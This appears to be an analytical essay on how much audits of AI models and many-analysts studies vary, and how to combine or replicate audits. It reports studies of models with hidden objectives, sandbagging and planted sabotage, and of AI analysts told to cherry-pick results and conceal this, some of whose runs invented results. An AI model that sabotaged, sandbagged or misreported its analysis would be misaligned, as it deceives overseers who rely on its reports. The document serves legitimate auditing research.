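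Students also differed in how much they used the AI's help. In the assisted session, 33 sent only messages the AI had suggested, 21 sent only their own, and 17 sent both. The AI agents in AuditBench also often left their tools unused.

The suggestions gave some students new ideas but narrowed the thinking of others. Twenty-four said they had considered attacks they might not otherwise have imagined, while six said the suggestions had steered their later messages. As a group, the students tried every type of attack with or without help. With help, a typical attack strategy was tried by about 22 students instead of 10, so individual students tried more strategies and their choices overlapped more.

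The other two agents influenced the reports more. When the second agent flagged a reply, the student recorded the same type of failure 96% of the time and the same severity 81% of the time. Students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. Seeing the agent's assessment would therefore probably make auditors agree more, as a shared briefing does.

Some students may have accepted the labels without much thought. The students recorded the agent's failure type for 264 replies but counted only 51 messages as successful attacks, so at least 213 of those labels were for attacks they did not count as successful.

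The students decided which attacks had succeeded, and nobody else checked. The agent flagged 89% of all replies, which may have lowered the students' standard for calling something a failure, so part of the increase could be false alarms. Experts could settle this by rating the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

### What users bring to the audit

Park and colleagues cite research in which auditors' experiences, identities and expectations influenced which harms they looked for and recognised. In another study they cite, young people who audited generative AI most often identified biases about race and gender. Ordinary users have also found failures that experts missed because the failures appeared only in particular everyday situations.

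Such differences in background would make results vary more between auditors. A tool that gives everyone the same suggestions could reduce this variation by drawing auditors away from what they know best, but it could also make them miss findings they would otherwise have made. The 71 students all took the same university course, so their backgrounds probably differed less than those of auditors recruited from the public would.

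Background can also affect how much people trust a tool. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found no significant increase in lay users' trust when they received explanations, even though they reported understanding the explanations well. The data scientists who used SHAP and additive models, by contrast, tended to trust their tools too much. The result for lay users is an average, so some may have become more trusting and others less.

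People can also see the same findings and disagree about what matters. Park and colleagues showed the students' audit records to four professionals who evaluate AI for online shopping. All four saw the same summary screen, but their jobs required different decisions. One started with the most common type of failure, and another put severity before frequency. A third prioritized privacy, fairness and policy violations, however rare, and the fourth first examined safety and unequal treatment of different customers.

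### Weak tools or untrained users

Some of the poor results reflect weak tools. In the 2022 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues added an irrelevant tag to dog photographs and compared attribution maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, one common type of map scored 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a model that ignored it. Nobody could have used the strength of the highlighting on the tag to identify which model relied on it.

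Casper and colleagues found that most of 16 attribution methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using the model. When two auditors interpret a map from one of these methods differently, training them to read it more carefully will not help.

In other cases, the tool worked but users did not interpret its output well. The age chart did show a spike at 38, but seven of eleven data scientists did not question it. They had received only a printed tutorial, so proper training might have helped. However, none of these experiments randomly assigned people to receive training, and the evidence on whether prior knowledge helps is mixed. In the 2020 survey, more experienced people read the charts better. In the 2024 experiment, Kaur and colleagues found that neither experience nor a better understanding of the tools stopped people from accepting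 plausible wrong answers.

Auditors may reach more similar results when a tool leaves them less to interpret. The students mostly adopted ready-made assessments, and code reviewers who started from an AI review concentrated on the same lines. People who had to interpret a heat map gave a wide range of ratings to the same faulty model. These experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this pattern, but the pattern would explain why both readings have some support.

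There is much less evidence on how people use tools that show a language model's internals. The team in the sandbagging game did not trust its probes, which pointed towards the right answer, but that was only one team. A direct test would have many people audit the same sound and faulty models, some with a sparse autoencoder or activation oracle and some without, and compare both the average and the spread of their verdicts. Giving a third group tool output that the researchers had checked and corrected would help show how many errors came from the tool and how many from its users.

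## Independent analysts with no answer key

Researchers who test interpretability tools often plant faults in the models, so they can tell which users are right. Auditors of ordinary models have no such answer key, and neither do scientists who analyse survey or market data. In a many-analysts study, organisers give independent teams the same data and question, then compare their answers. Without a known answer, the organisers cannot measure how often teams detect real effects or report false ones, but they can measure reproducibility and try to find out why teams disagree.

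Extra teams show how much a result depends on the analyst, but they add no data. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis for Many-Analysts and Multiverse Studies*, give the uncertainty of the average answer from K teams as

√(se² + τ²/K)

where se is the uncertainty that comes from the data and τ is the spread that comes from the teams' different methods. With se = 0.15 and τ = 0.10, the uncertainty is 0.18 for one team and 0.153 for ten, and it never falls below 0.15. Someone who treated the ten analyses as ten separate datasets would get 0.057, which is far too confident. The same limit applies to ten auditors who read one fixed set of transcripts. Auditors who each question the model themselves do collect new data.

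### Three studies of human teams

In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and 9 did not, according to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026). Two teams drawn at random would therefore have agreed 56% of the time. The split probably exaggerates the disagreement, since two nearly identical estimates can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance. All 29 teams used different statistical models. Silberzahn and colleagues reported that neither expertise nor prior belief readily explained the differences in results.

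In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) recorded their teams' work in much more detail. They gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams produced 1,253 estimates. A little over half were not significantly different from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive.

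The teams also had to state a conclusion, and 16 of them gave two, one for each measure of immigration. Of the 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 called it untestable with these data. Two conclusions drawn at random would agree about 45% of the time.

Breznau and colleagues identified 166 decisions behind the estimates, such as which countries to include, and tried to predict the results from the 107 that at least three teams had made. Those decisions explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates. Expertise, attitudes and prior beliefs explained at most 1.2%, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

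Engzell (2023) objected in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that this figure mixes differences between teams with differences between one team's own models. Teams ran an average of 17.5 models each, often one for each survey question. In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke put the differences between teams at 11.2% of the total variance. The teams' choices and characteristics left 82.4% of that part unexplained, or about 9% of the total. The 89% of variance within teams cannot be used as a measure of within-auditor variance, because a team that runs one model for pensions and another for housing is not repeating the same analysis.

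Some of the unexplained variance may also come from how choices combine. Breznau and colleagues simulated 2,304 models, and 23 choices explained only about 16% of the variance in the results. Because a simulated result depends entirely on the choices, adding up their separate effects probably misses most of what they do together.

Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses about financial markets. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that the spread between teams was about as large as the ordinary statistical uncertainty within one analysis. A reader who saw only one team's margin of error would have missed a second source of uncertainty of similar size. Menkveld and colleagues found less spread among teams whose work was reproducible or highly rated by peers, but Breznau and colleagues judge that such measures explained little of the variation. The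 Menkveld project took 343 researchers and about 27 years of combined work, which helps explain why nobody runs such studies routinely.

Expertise may matter more in some fields. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 groups analysed the same brain recordings, made by shining light through the skull. At least 80% of the groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses about one dataset. The results varied with the researchers' experience, possibly because cleaning a noisy signal takes practice that a survey analysis does not.

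### A dispute about prior beliefs

Before they saw the data, Breznau's participants said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The original analysis tested these views together with the modelling choices. If people's views affect their results through the choices they make, holding those choices fixed will hide the effect.

In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) left teams' modelling choices out of their regression. They found that teams in favour of immigration reported effects 0.085 points more positive, on a standardised scale, than teams against it (p = 0.008). Five modelling choices accounted for about two thirds of this gap. The regression, which included discipline and skill as well as views on immigration, explained only about 7% of the variance.

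In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) attribute the result to a coding error that effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams. When they corrected the error, the effect was no longer significant. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, reports that Auspurg and Brüderl also tried 81 alternative specifications and found no significant effect in any. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reject the criticism and point out that they had acknowledged their small sample.

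The evidence that beliefs affected the estimates is weak. The average estimates were 0.014 for teams in favour of immigration and −0.019 for teams against it, and this small gap became large only after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for academic discipline. In this dispute, too, two pairs of researchers analysed the same data differently and reached opposite conclusions.

### Questions with more than one reading

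Engzell's other main objection is that the teams were not all testing the same hypothesis. "Immigration" could mean how many immigrants live in a country or how many have recently arrived. "Support for social policy" covered six survey questions on topics from pensions to housing. Immigration could affect support for one policy but not another, so two teams with different results might both be right.

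Breznau and Rinke answer that substantial variation remained after they adjusted for the measures each team used. They concede that nobody yet knows how much a more precise question would have reduced the variation.

Gao and Xiao's experiment with AI analysts supports Engzell for some questions. They gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for one investment fund and six hypotheses modelled on Menkveld's. For the hypothesis about how trading volume had changed, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, and 95% of the variance came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points, so the agents had answered two different questions, each consistently.

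But for the hypothesis about market efficiency, the most influential choice explained only 17% of the variance. Gao and Xiao (2026) found similarly mixed results in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, which used AI agents to reanalyse 324 papers under many defensible combinations of choices. The definition of the outcome was the most influential choice more often than any other, but in only 21% of the papers where any choice made a difference.

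To remove ambiguity, Bertran and colleagues told every AI analyst exactly which quantity to estimate. For the football data, this was the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card between players with dark and light skin. The analysts still disagreed widely, on one dataset even about the direction of the effect, so vague questions cannot fully explain the disagreement. It is unknown how much the precise wording helped, because no analysts received a vaguer version.

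Specifying the method as well may narrow the spread further. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one of the human teams in the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around that team's.

A model audit can easily start from a vague question, and two auditors can then reach opposite answers without either making a mistake. For example, if a developer asks whether a model flatters its users, one auditor may test whether it overpraises poems, while another may test whether it agrees with false statements.

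### What instructions do to AI analysts

Bertran and colleagues varied the instructions as well as the data. They used three datasets: the football data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys with questions about television news. Four AI models from 2025, all well behind current ones, did the analysis. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also reviewed the runs under separate instructions. It read the full record of every run, including its own, and rejected runs with serious faults, such as invented results. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

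Each analyst received one of five sets of instructions. The most sceptical set said that the hypothesis was probably false. The most extreme set told the analyst to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by any means and to leave this out of the report. The share of analysts who declared the hypothesis supported differed between these two sets by 34 percentage points on the election data and by 66 on the programming trial.

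These figures mostly measure the effect of telling analysts to look for supporting evidence. The difference was modest when the instructions only described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible. A developer who mentions a suspicion to an AI auditor should therefore influence its results much less than one who orders it to find evidence.

Bertran and colleagues could assign the instructions while keeping the data, the question and the model the same. Studies of human teams cannot isolate the effect of a belief this way, because people choose their own beliefs and also differ in discipline, training and habits. Borjas and Breznau had to adjust for these differences statistically, and their result depends on how they did it.

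The AI reviewer rejected 57% of runs under the most extreme instructions and 21% under the sceptical ones, so the runs that passed are no longer comparable. Comparing all runs, including the rejected ones, gives a cleaner estimate of the instructions' effect. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap in results between instructions but did not close it.

An instruction to believe something may also work differently from a belief a person holds. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave Breznau's immigration task to two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each agent ran the task 20 times independently under each of three sets of instructions. The table shows in how many runs the agent concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy.

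| Instructions | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| "You believe the hypothesis and want tougher immigration laws" | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select the defensible results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief changed which methods the agents used but barely changed their average estimates. The increases in support in the second row are small enough to be due to chance.

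Telling Claude Code to select favourable results reversed most of its conclusions but changed its estimates little. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The way it reached conclusions changed more. Under neutral instructions, 10 of its 20 conclusions cited a rule fixed in advance, such as requiring four of six results to be negative and significant, but only 2 did when it was told to select. Someone who compared only the numbers in two of these reports could miss that their conclusions were opposite.

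Runs with the same neutral instructions also involved very different amounts of work. Claude Code fitted between 14 and 107 statistical models per run, and Codex between 2 and 58. Two runs of the same agent can therefore differ in thoroughness even when neither is given less time.

Letting AI analysts see each other's work can produce agreement without improving the analysis. Written reviews from other AI agents left the spread of results among Gao and Xiao's agents almost unchanged. The agents then read the five highest-rated reports, and the spread shrank sharply, largely because they imitated what they had read. In trial runs without proper isolation, some agents had already found and copied other agents' results.

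### Answering a question and searching for problems

An auditor has to search a model for suspicious behaviour and then decide whether each example is a real problem. Two auditors who search the same model may produce different lists that are both correct but incomplete. If they disagree about whether a particular example is a real problem, at least one of them is wrong, provided they are answering the same precise question.

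*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, October 2026) shows how differently the same AI models can perform on the two tasks. Two AI agents each independently investigated the research questions of 20 published papers based on an American cancer registry. An AI judge compared the 39 usable reports with the papers and found no contradiction in any central conclusion. The judge may have been lenient, because it was the same model that had written about half of the reports.

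Six AI analysts then searched the papers' methods for choices that could overturn a finding. Four of the analysts were based on the two models that had written the reports. The analysts flagged 55 of 579 findings, and 41 of those 55 were each flagged by only one analyst. Liu and colleagues conclude that the analysts complement each other.

That conclusion is doubtful, because false alarms would produce the same pattern. A medical expert on the team examined ten flagged cases and found that in nine, no defensible alternative led to an important change. The tenth needed further review. If most flags are mistaken, a second analyst would mostly add more false alarms.

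However, the six analysts' flags overlapped more than chance would predict. Fourteen findings received flags from more than one analyst, compared with about 4 if each analyst had flagged the same number of findings at random. The case that the expert left open appears to have been one of these 14, but one case is weak evidence.

Software usability researchers have known this pattern for decades and call it the evaluator effect. An evaluator inspects a program, or watches people use it, and lists its usability problems. In 2001, Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed 11 studies in which several evaluators had assessed the same system by the same method. They measured agreement between two evaluators as the number of problems both listed divided by the number at least one listed. If one evaluator lists six problems, another lists five and two are the same, agreement is 2/9, or 22%. Average agreement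 in the studies ranged from 5% to 65%, and both novice and experienced evaluators showed the effect.

Low agreement of this kind does not require evaluators to have different skills or interests. Suppose each evaluator notices each problem with probability p, independently of the other. The chance that both notice it is p², and the chance that at least one does is 2p − p², so the expected agreement is roughly

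p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

Two equally good evaluators who each find half of the problems would agree on only a third of their combined list. Agreement of 5% corresponds to each evaluator finding about 10% of the problems, and agreement of 65% corresponds to each finding about 79%. False alarms would lower agreement further.

In an earlier experiment in 1998, Jacobsen, Hertzum and Bonnie John had four evaluators watch the same video recordings of people using a program. Together, the evaluators listed 93 different problems. Of these, 20% appeared on all four evaluators' lists and 46% appeared on only one. Since everyone had watched the same recordings, the evaluators must have differed in what they noticed or in what they counted as a problem.

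Given these figures, the problems cannot all have been equally easy to notice. If they had been, and 46% were found by only one evaluator, only about 2% would have been found by all four. The program probably had some obvious problems that everyone saw and many that were easy to miss or open to dispute. Auditors of a model could likewise generally agree on its most obvious habits and overlap little on the rest.

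The evaluators then each chose the ten most severe problems from the combined list of 93. No problem appeared on all four lists, so the evaluators disagreed about severity even when they were judging the same problems.

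## How many auditors to use and how to replicate an audit

Together, the four usability evaluators listed roughly twice as many problems as each of them did on average. Auditors of a model can also find more problems by pooling the findings of separate audits. But the pooled findings also include every auditor's false alarms, and they still miss any problem that nobody thought to look for.

### Several audits of the same kind

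If one audit finds a problem with probability p, it misses the problem with probability 1 − p. All of n independent audits miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Anthropic's AI investigator, working alone, found a model's hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. At that rate, the chance that at least one audit finds it would be 43% with four audits, 75% with ten and 95% with 22. Each audit adds less than the one before. The second raises the chance by 11 percentage points and the tenth by less than four.

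The formula holds well for fresh runs of one AI agent on one model, because the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. However, it counts a success whenever any report contains the right answer, even if nobody recognises it. When Anthropic had another agent combine ten reports, the success rate was only 42%, about what the formula gives for four reports. Simply accepting any answer that appeared in at least two of the ten reports would have succeeded 38% of the time, provided that no wrong answer appeared twice.

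Recognising the right answer more reliably can therefore help more than running extra audits. A reader who never overlooked the right answer would raise the success rate from 42% to 75% with the same ten reports, whereas giving ten new reports to a second combining agent would raise it to 66% at best. Anthropic's red-teaming agent also relies heavily on a reader. It holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person has to review the many suspicious transcripts it produces.

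### A second auditor or a second attempt

In the mixed pool described earlier, half the auditors find a problem 90% of the time and half find it 10% of the time. If a manager draws two auditors at random, each misses the problem 50% of the time on average, so both miss it 25% of the time and the pair catches it 75% of the time. If the manager instead has one randomly drawn auditor do the audit twice, a strong auditor has a 1% chance of missing the problem both times (0.1²) and a weak one has an 81% chance (0.9²). The average is 41%, so the catch rate is only 59%.

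The gap of 0.16 is exactly the between-auditor variance. If m is the average of p_a, two different auditors both miss with probability (1 − m)², while one auditor misses twice with probability

E[(1 − p_a)²] = (1 − m)² + Var(p_a)

Using a second auditor therefore raises the chance of catching the problem by Var(p_a) more than a second attempt by the same auditor does. This advantage can grow as the manager buys more audits. Four different auditors from the mixed pool would catch the problem 94% of the time, compared with 67% for one auditor working four times.

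In the uniform pool, where everyone has p = 0.5, a second attempt by the same auditor helps as much as a second auditor. In practice, a person's second attempt usually helps less, because the person remembers the first one and may return to the same hunch. AI agents don't have this problem. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 audited the same models, most of the variance in their scores came from differences between runs of the same auditor, so rerunning one of them may give much of the benefit of using both.

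A manager who knows which auditors are strong should not choose among them at random. Two attempts by a strong auditor succeed 99% of the time, compared with 91% for a strong and a weak auditor together. But neither years of experience nor one impressive find predicted skill well among code reviewers, so most managers will not know which auditors are strong without testing them on several prepared models.

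### Problems that everybody misses

Suppose instead that all auditors are equally good but the problems differ. Half the problems are easy and half are hard, and every auditor finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The average catch rate is still 50%, but two auditors together now find 59% of the problems instead of 75%, because the second auditor mostly finds the same easy ones. Ten auditors find 83%, although the pooling formula with p = 0.5 gives 99.9%.

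The loss for two auditors is again 0.16, but here it equals the variance in difficulty between problems. A second auditor is therefore more valuable than a second attempt by the same auditor when auditors differ from each other, but both are less valuable when some problems are harder for every auditor. A manager cannot tell from the overall catch rate which of these situations applies.

Some problems may be impossible to find with a given method. If 20% of a model's problems never show up in chat, auditors with only chat access can't find more than 80%, however many of them there are. In the saboteur test, Treutlein and colleagues trained the models on real examples of Anthropic's internal work and concluded that, without data from the relevant kinds of task, saboteurs would be hard to tell from benign models. Ten outside teams that tested only ordinary consumer questions could easily have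 cleared all three saboteurs. The models also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, so a team that tested coding would have had a better chance of catching them.

A second auditor is most useful if the second audit is likely to miss different things from the first. In AuditBench, the agent did better with Petri transcripts on models that defer to users, and better with chat alone on models that withhold information to protect animals. The table uses these results to give a rough estimate of the chance that at least one of two independent runs finds the behaviour, assuming all models with the same behaviour are equally hard to audit.

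| Two runs | Deference to users | Protecting animals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with chat alone | 46% | 99.6% | 73% |
| Both with Petri transcripts | 87% | 82% | 85% |
| One of each | 74% | 97% | 85% |

The mixed pair does as well on average as the better of the two matched pairs and much better than the worse one. A developer who does not know what is wrong with the model cannot know which matched pair would do better, so mixing the tools is a sensible default.

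### How false alarms build up

If each of n independent auditors has probability f of raising a false alarm on a clean model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With f = 0.1 and five auditors, at least one would raise a false alarm on 41% of clean models.

Suppose a developer has 100 models, of which 10 have a problem. Each auditor catches a problem half the time and raises a false alarm on 10% of clean models. The developer can act when any auditor reports a problem or only when several do.

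| Rule for acting | Faulty models flagged, of 10 | Clean models flagged, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor reports a problem | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Any of five auditors does | 9.7 | 36.9 |
| At least two of five do | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| At least three of five do | 5.0 | 0.8 |

Requiring two reports here catches more faulty models than a single auditor would and flags fewer clean ones. But with a harder problem, which each audit finds only 13% of the time, at least one of five audits would find it 50% of the time, while at least two would find it only 13% of the time. Five audits under this rule would therefore catch the problem no more often than a single audit would. The rule would also fail to remove false alarms that auditors share, such as the suspicion of a harmless copy of the reference model in the sandbagging game.

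Testing each suspicion on the model is usually better than counting how many auditors share it. Testing a specific claim takes much less work than finding it. Anthropic's evaluation agent receives a description of a behaviour and builds a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of the agent's failures involved a small set of subtle or rare behaviours, so a failed test would be a poor reason to dismiss a report of such a behaviour.

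### Estimating what nobody has found

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can also estimate how many problems two auditors have both missed. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and catch a second batch. If half the fish in the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish.

Suppose auditor A lists 12 problems, auditor B lists 10, and six problems are on both lists. A found six of B's 10 problems, which suggests that A finds about 60% of all problems. If A's 12 problems are 60% of the total, the total is 20. The general formula is

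N ≈ n_A × n_B / m

where n_A and n_B are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of problems on both. The two auditors have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different problems, so about four are still missing. With lists this short, the estimate is rough, and a total of 25 or even 30 would still be plausible.

The calculation works only if each auditor is equally likely to find a problem whether or not the other finds it. This isn't true when some problems are easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 10 easy problems, which each auditor finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 20% of the time. On average, each auditor lists 13 problems, and about nine are on both lists. The estimated total is 19, but the true total is 30. Together, the auditors would have found about 17 problems and would think that two were left, when there were 13. Auditors who read each other's notes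 would also underestimate the total, because their lists would overlap more.

False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If A and B each added three false alarms that the other did not report to the lists in the original example, the estimate would rise from 20 to about 32. Somebody therefore has to check the findings before counting them.

The result also depends on who decides whether two findings are the same. A lenient grader who counted eight shared problems in the original lists instead of six would lower the estimate to one missing problem, and a strict grader who counted four would raise it to 12. The model must also stay the same between the two audits, so the calculation can't be done if the developer fixes A's findings before B starts.

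These errors will not reliably cancel. Once somebody has removed the false alarms, it's safest to treat the estimate as a minimum. Little overlap is then a good sign that many problems remain undiscovered, but a large overlap may only mean that both auditors found the easy ones. Developers could test how well the method works for audits by planting 20 behaviours in one model and comparing the estimate with the true number.

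### One long audit or several short ones

A developer with a fixed number of hours has to decide how many auditors to divide them among. If every hour of work has the same chance of finding a problem, the division makes no difference. Hypothesis fixation is a reason to run several short audits, because an auditor who starts with the wrong idea may waste all the remaining time. But each auditor also needs time to learn the tools and the model, which is a reason to run fewer, longer audits.

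Suppose the developer has 40 hours to spend on audits, and half of all auditors settle on a wrong idea at the start and never find the problem. The others have the same chance of finding it in every hour and take ten hours on average. The table gives the chance that at least one audit finds the problem.

| Division of 40 hours | No preparation needed | Eight hours of preparation per audit |
|---|---|---|
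| One audit of 40 hours | 49% | 48% |
| Two audits of 20 hours | 68% | 58% |
| Four audits of 10 hours | 78% | 32% |

If no preparation is needed, four short audits are best. If each auditor needs eight hours to prepare, two audits are the best choice and four are the worst. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why no one number of audits is always best. People who must learn unfamiliar tools should get longer audits than an AI agent that needs no preparation. Even an agent needs enough time to follow up on what it finds. GPT-5.6 Sol did in the wiki investigation, where its score was still rising at two hours.

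In the sandbagging game, new people who had not heard the first team's suspicions would probably have made better use of the last 80 hours, even though they would have needed some time to prepare.

Auditors who work at the same time should submit their findings before they meet, just as code reviewers should. Agreement between auditors is also more informative when they were briefed differently. If one auditor knows what the developer suspects and another, given an open brief, reports the same problem, the second report is independent confirmation because nobody suggested the problem to that auditor.

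A blind check, in which the organiser hides the model being audited among clean models and models with planted behaviours, takes more work but provides information that an ordinary audit cannot. An auditor who raises no false alarms on 29 clean models probably has a false-alarm rate below 10%, because an auditor with a 10% rate would do this only about 5% of the time. Samuel Bowman took up to two hours to classify five models, so at that pace 29 would take up to about 12 hours. That is a reasonable amount of time for an auditor whose verdicts will help decide whether a developer releases its models, but Bowman also relied on about 2,100 automated transcripts, and the organisers would have to generate a new set for new models.

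### Rerunning, rereading and starting afresh

People who say they have replicated an audit may mean that they repeated the first auditor's steps, reread the same records, or investigated the model without using the earlier work.

| Kind of replication | What the second auditor starts with | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the steps | The original prompts, tools and settings | Findings that came from luck, a mistake or a faulty tool |
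| Rereading the records | The original transcripts and other evidence | Evidence that the first auditor overlooked or misjudged |
| Starting afresh | The model and a general task | Either kind of error, and problems the first auditor never brought out |

Rerunning an auditor's steps once is rarely enough, because the model's replies vary. One technique in the four-team game revealed information about the hidden objective in 11.4% of samples. A second auditor who tried it once would see nothing 89% of the time, even though the finding was real, and would need 25 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

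Rereading an audit's transcripts can reveal only misbehaviour that appears in them. If a model misbehaves in 1% of relevant conversations and the first auditor held 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that none shows the misbehaviour. In that case, more people reading the same transcripts would still find nothing, while an auditor who held another 100 conversations would have a 63% chance of seeing it.

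In digital forensics, Graeme Horsman and Nina Sunde proposed a hierarchy of seven levels for checking an examiner's work, which Bauge and colleagues describe. At the first four levels, the reviewer looks only at the report, from confirming that the examiner completed the task to asking whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. At the fifth level, the reviewer checks a sample of the findings in the original data with a different tool or method, and at the sixth, all of them. Neither helps much to find evidence that the first examiner missed, because the reviewer follows up only what is in the report. At the seventh level, someone with no previous involvement examines the whole case again.

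Bauge and colleagues consider a full re-examination so expensive that it may be practical only in extraordinary cases. AI agents make it more practical for model audits, because a fresh run takes computing time instead of weeks of an expert's work. People still have to judge the results. The idea that checks higher in the hierarchy catch more errors is also an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured how many more they catch.

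When a fresh audit gives a different result, it is also the hardest to interpret, because everything about the two audits may differ. The transcripts can narrow down the cause. If, for example, only the second auditor reports sabotage but the first auditor's transcripts contain it too, the first auditor overlooked or misjudged it. If the first auditor's transcripts contain no sabotage, the two auditors brought out different behaviour. Rerunning both sets of prompts many times will show whether the first auditor chose less revealing prompts or was just unlucky.

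### METR's work at Anthropic

Most outside assessments of AI companies mix these kinds of replication. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team works in Anthropic's offices and uses the company's equipment and internal tools. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data.

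METR's earlier reviews drew on less evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. In the forensic hierarchy, this is a fourth-level check, which can reveal a weak argument but not a dangerous habit that Anthropic's own auditors missed.

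METR also had extensive non-public data when it reviewed another section of the same report, which covered how much AI was speeding up the company's research rather than unwanted behaviour in a model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two groups had much the same information and still differed on the threshold, which shows the value of rereading the evidence as well as the report.

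Readers outside the company can't repeat that exercise because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another team might well have reached a different conclusion, which is a good reason to let a second outside group read the unredacted evidence even if the public can't.

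For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also used the same process to assess Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Using one assessor makes the companies easier to compare, but a weakness in METR's method could affect all four results. A second round would not measure how repeatable METR's assessments are, because the companies would have newer models by then, and a different result could reflect a change in the models as well as chance in the assessment.

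Employee-like access could help METR catch more problems while making its errors less independent of Anthropic's. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. This will help METR find the right data and tools, but it may also pass on the staff's assumptions about what is harmless. METR could keep some independence by having one or two team members investigate a model and write down their findings before they speak to the people who audited it.

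### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with four outside organisations. Transluce's announcement and the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that each organisation has its own task.

| Assessor | Main task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether safeguards would detect it |
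| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

Four assessors with four different tasks audit different things. If only Apollo reports a problem, the other three may have left it out because it was outside their tasks, not because they looked for it and disagreed. Neither the pooling formula nor capture-recapture therefore applies.

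Dividing the work this way can still be a good use of four teams. Suppose each of four areas has one problem, and a team that searches an area has a 50% chance of finding its problem. Four teams in different areas would find two problems on average. If all four searched the same area, they would find its problem 94% of the time but nothing in the other three. The drawback of dividing the work is that each "nothing found" result depends on a single team.

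METR's task is the closest to a fresh audit. Within the selected training run and agreed limits, METR sets its own priorities and can design its own searches and experiments to bring out misbehaviour. OpenAI has already tested and monitored the same run, so METR's findings could show how much the company's own auditors missed.

Transluce will mainly reread existing material, though it can also use some of its own tools and tests. Under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks from early December to study selected evaluations, a large number of earlier transcripts and a handful of models. But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so other researchers will not learn enough to try to replicate its work on those models.

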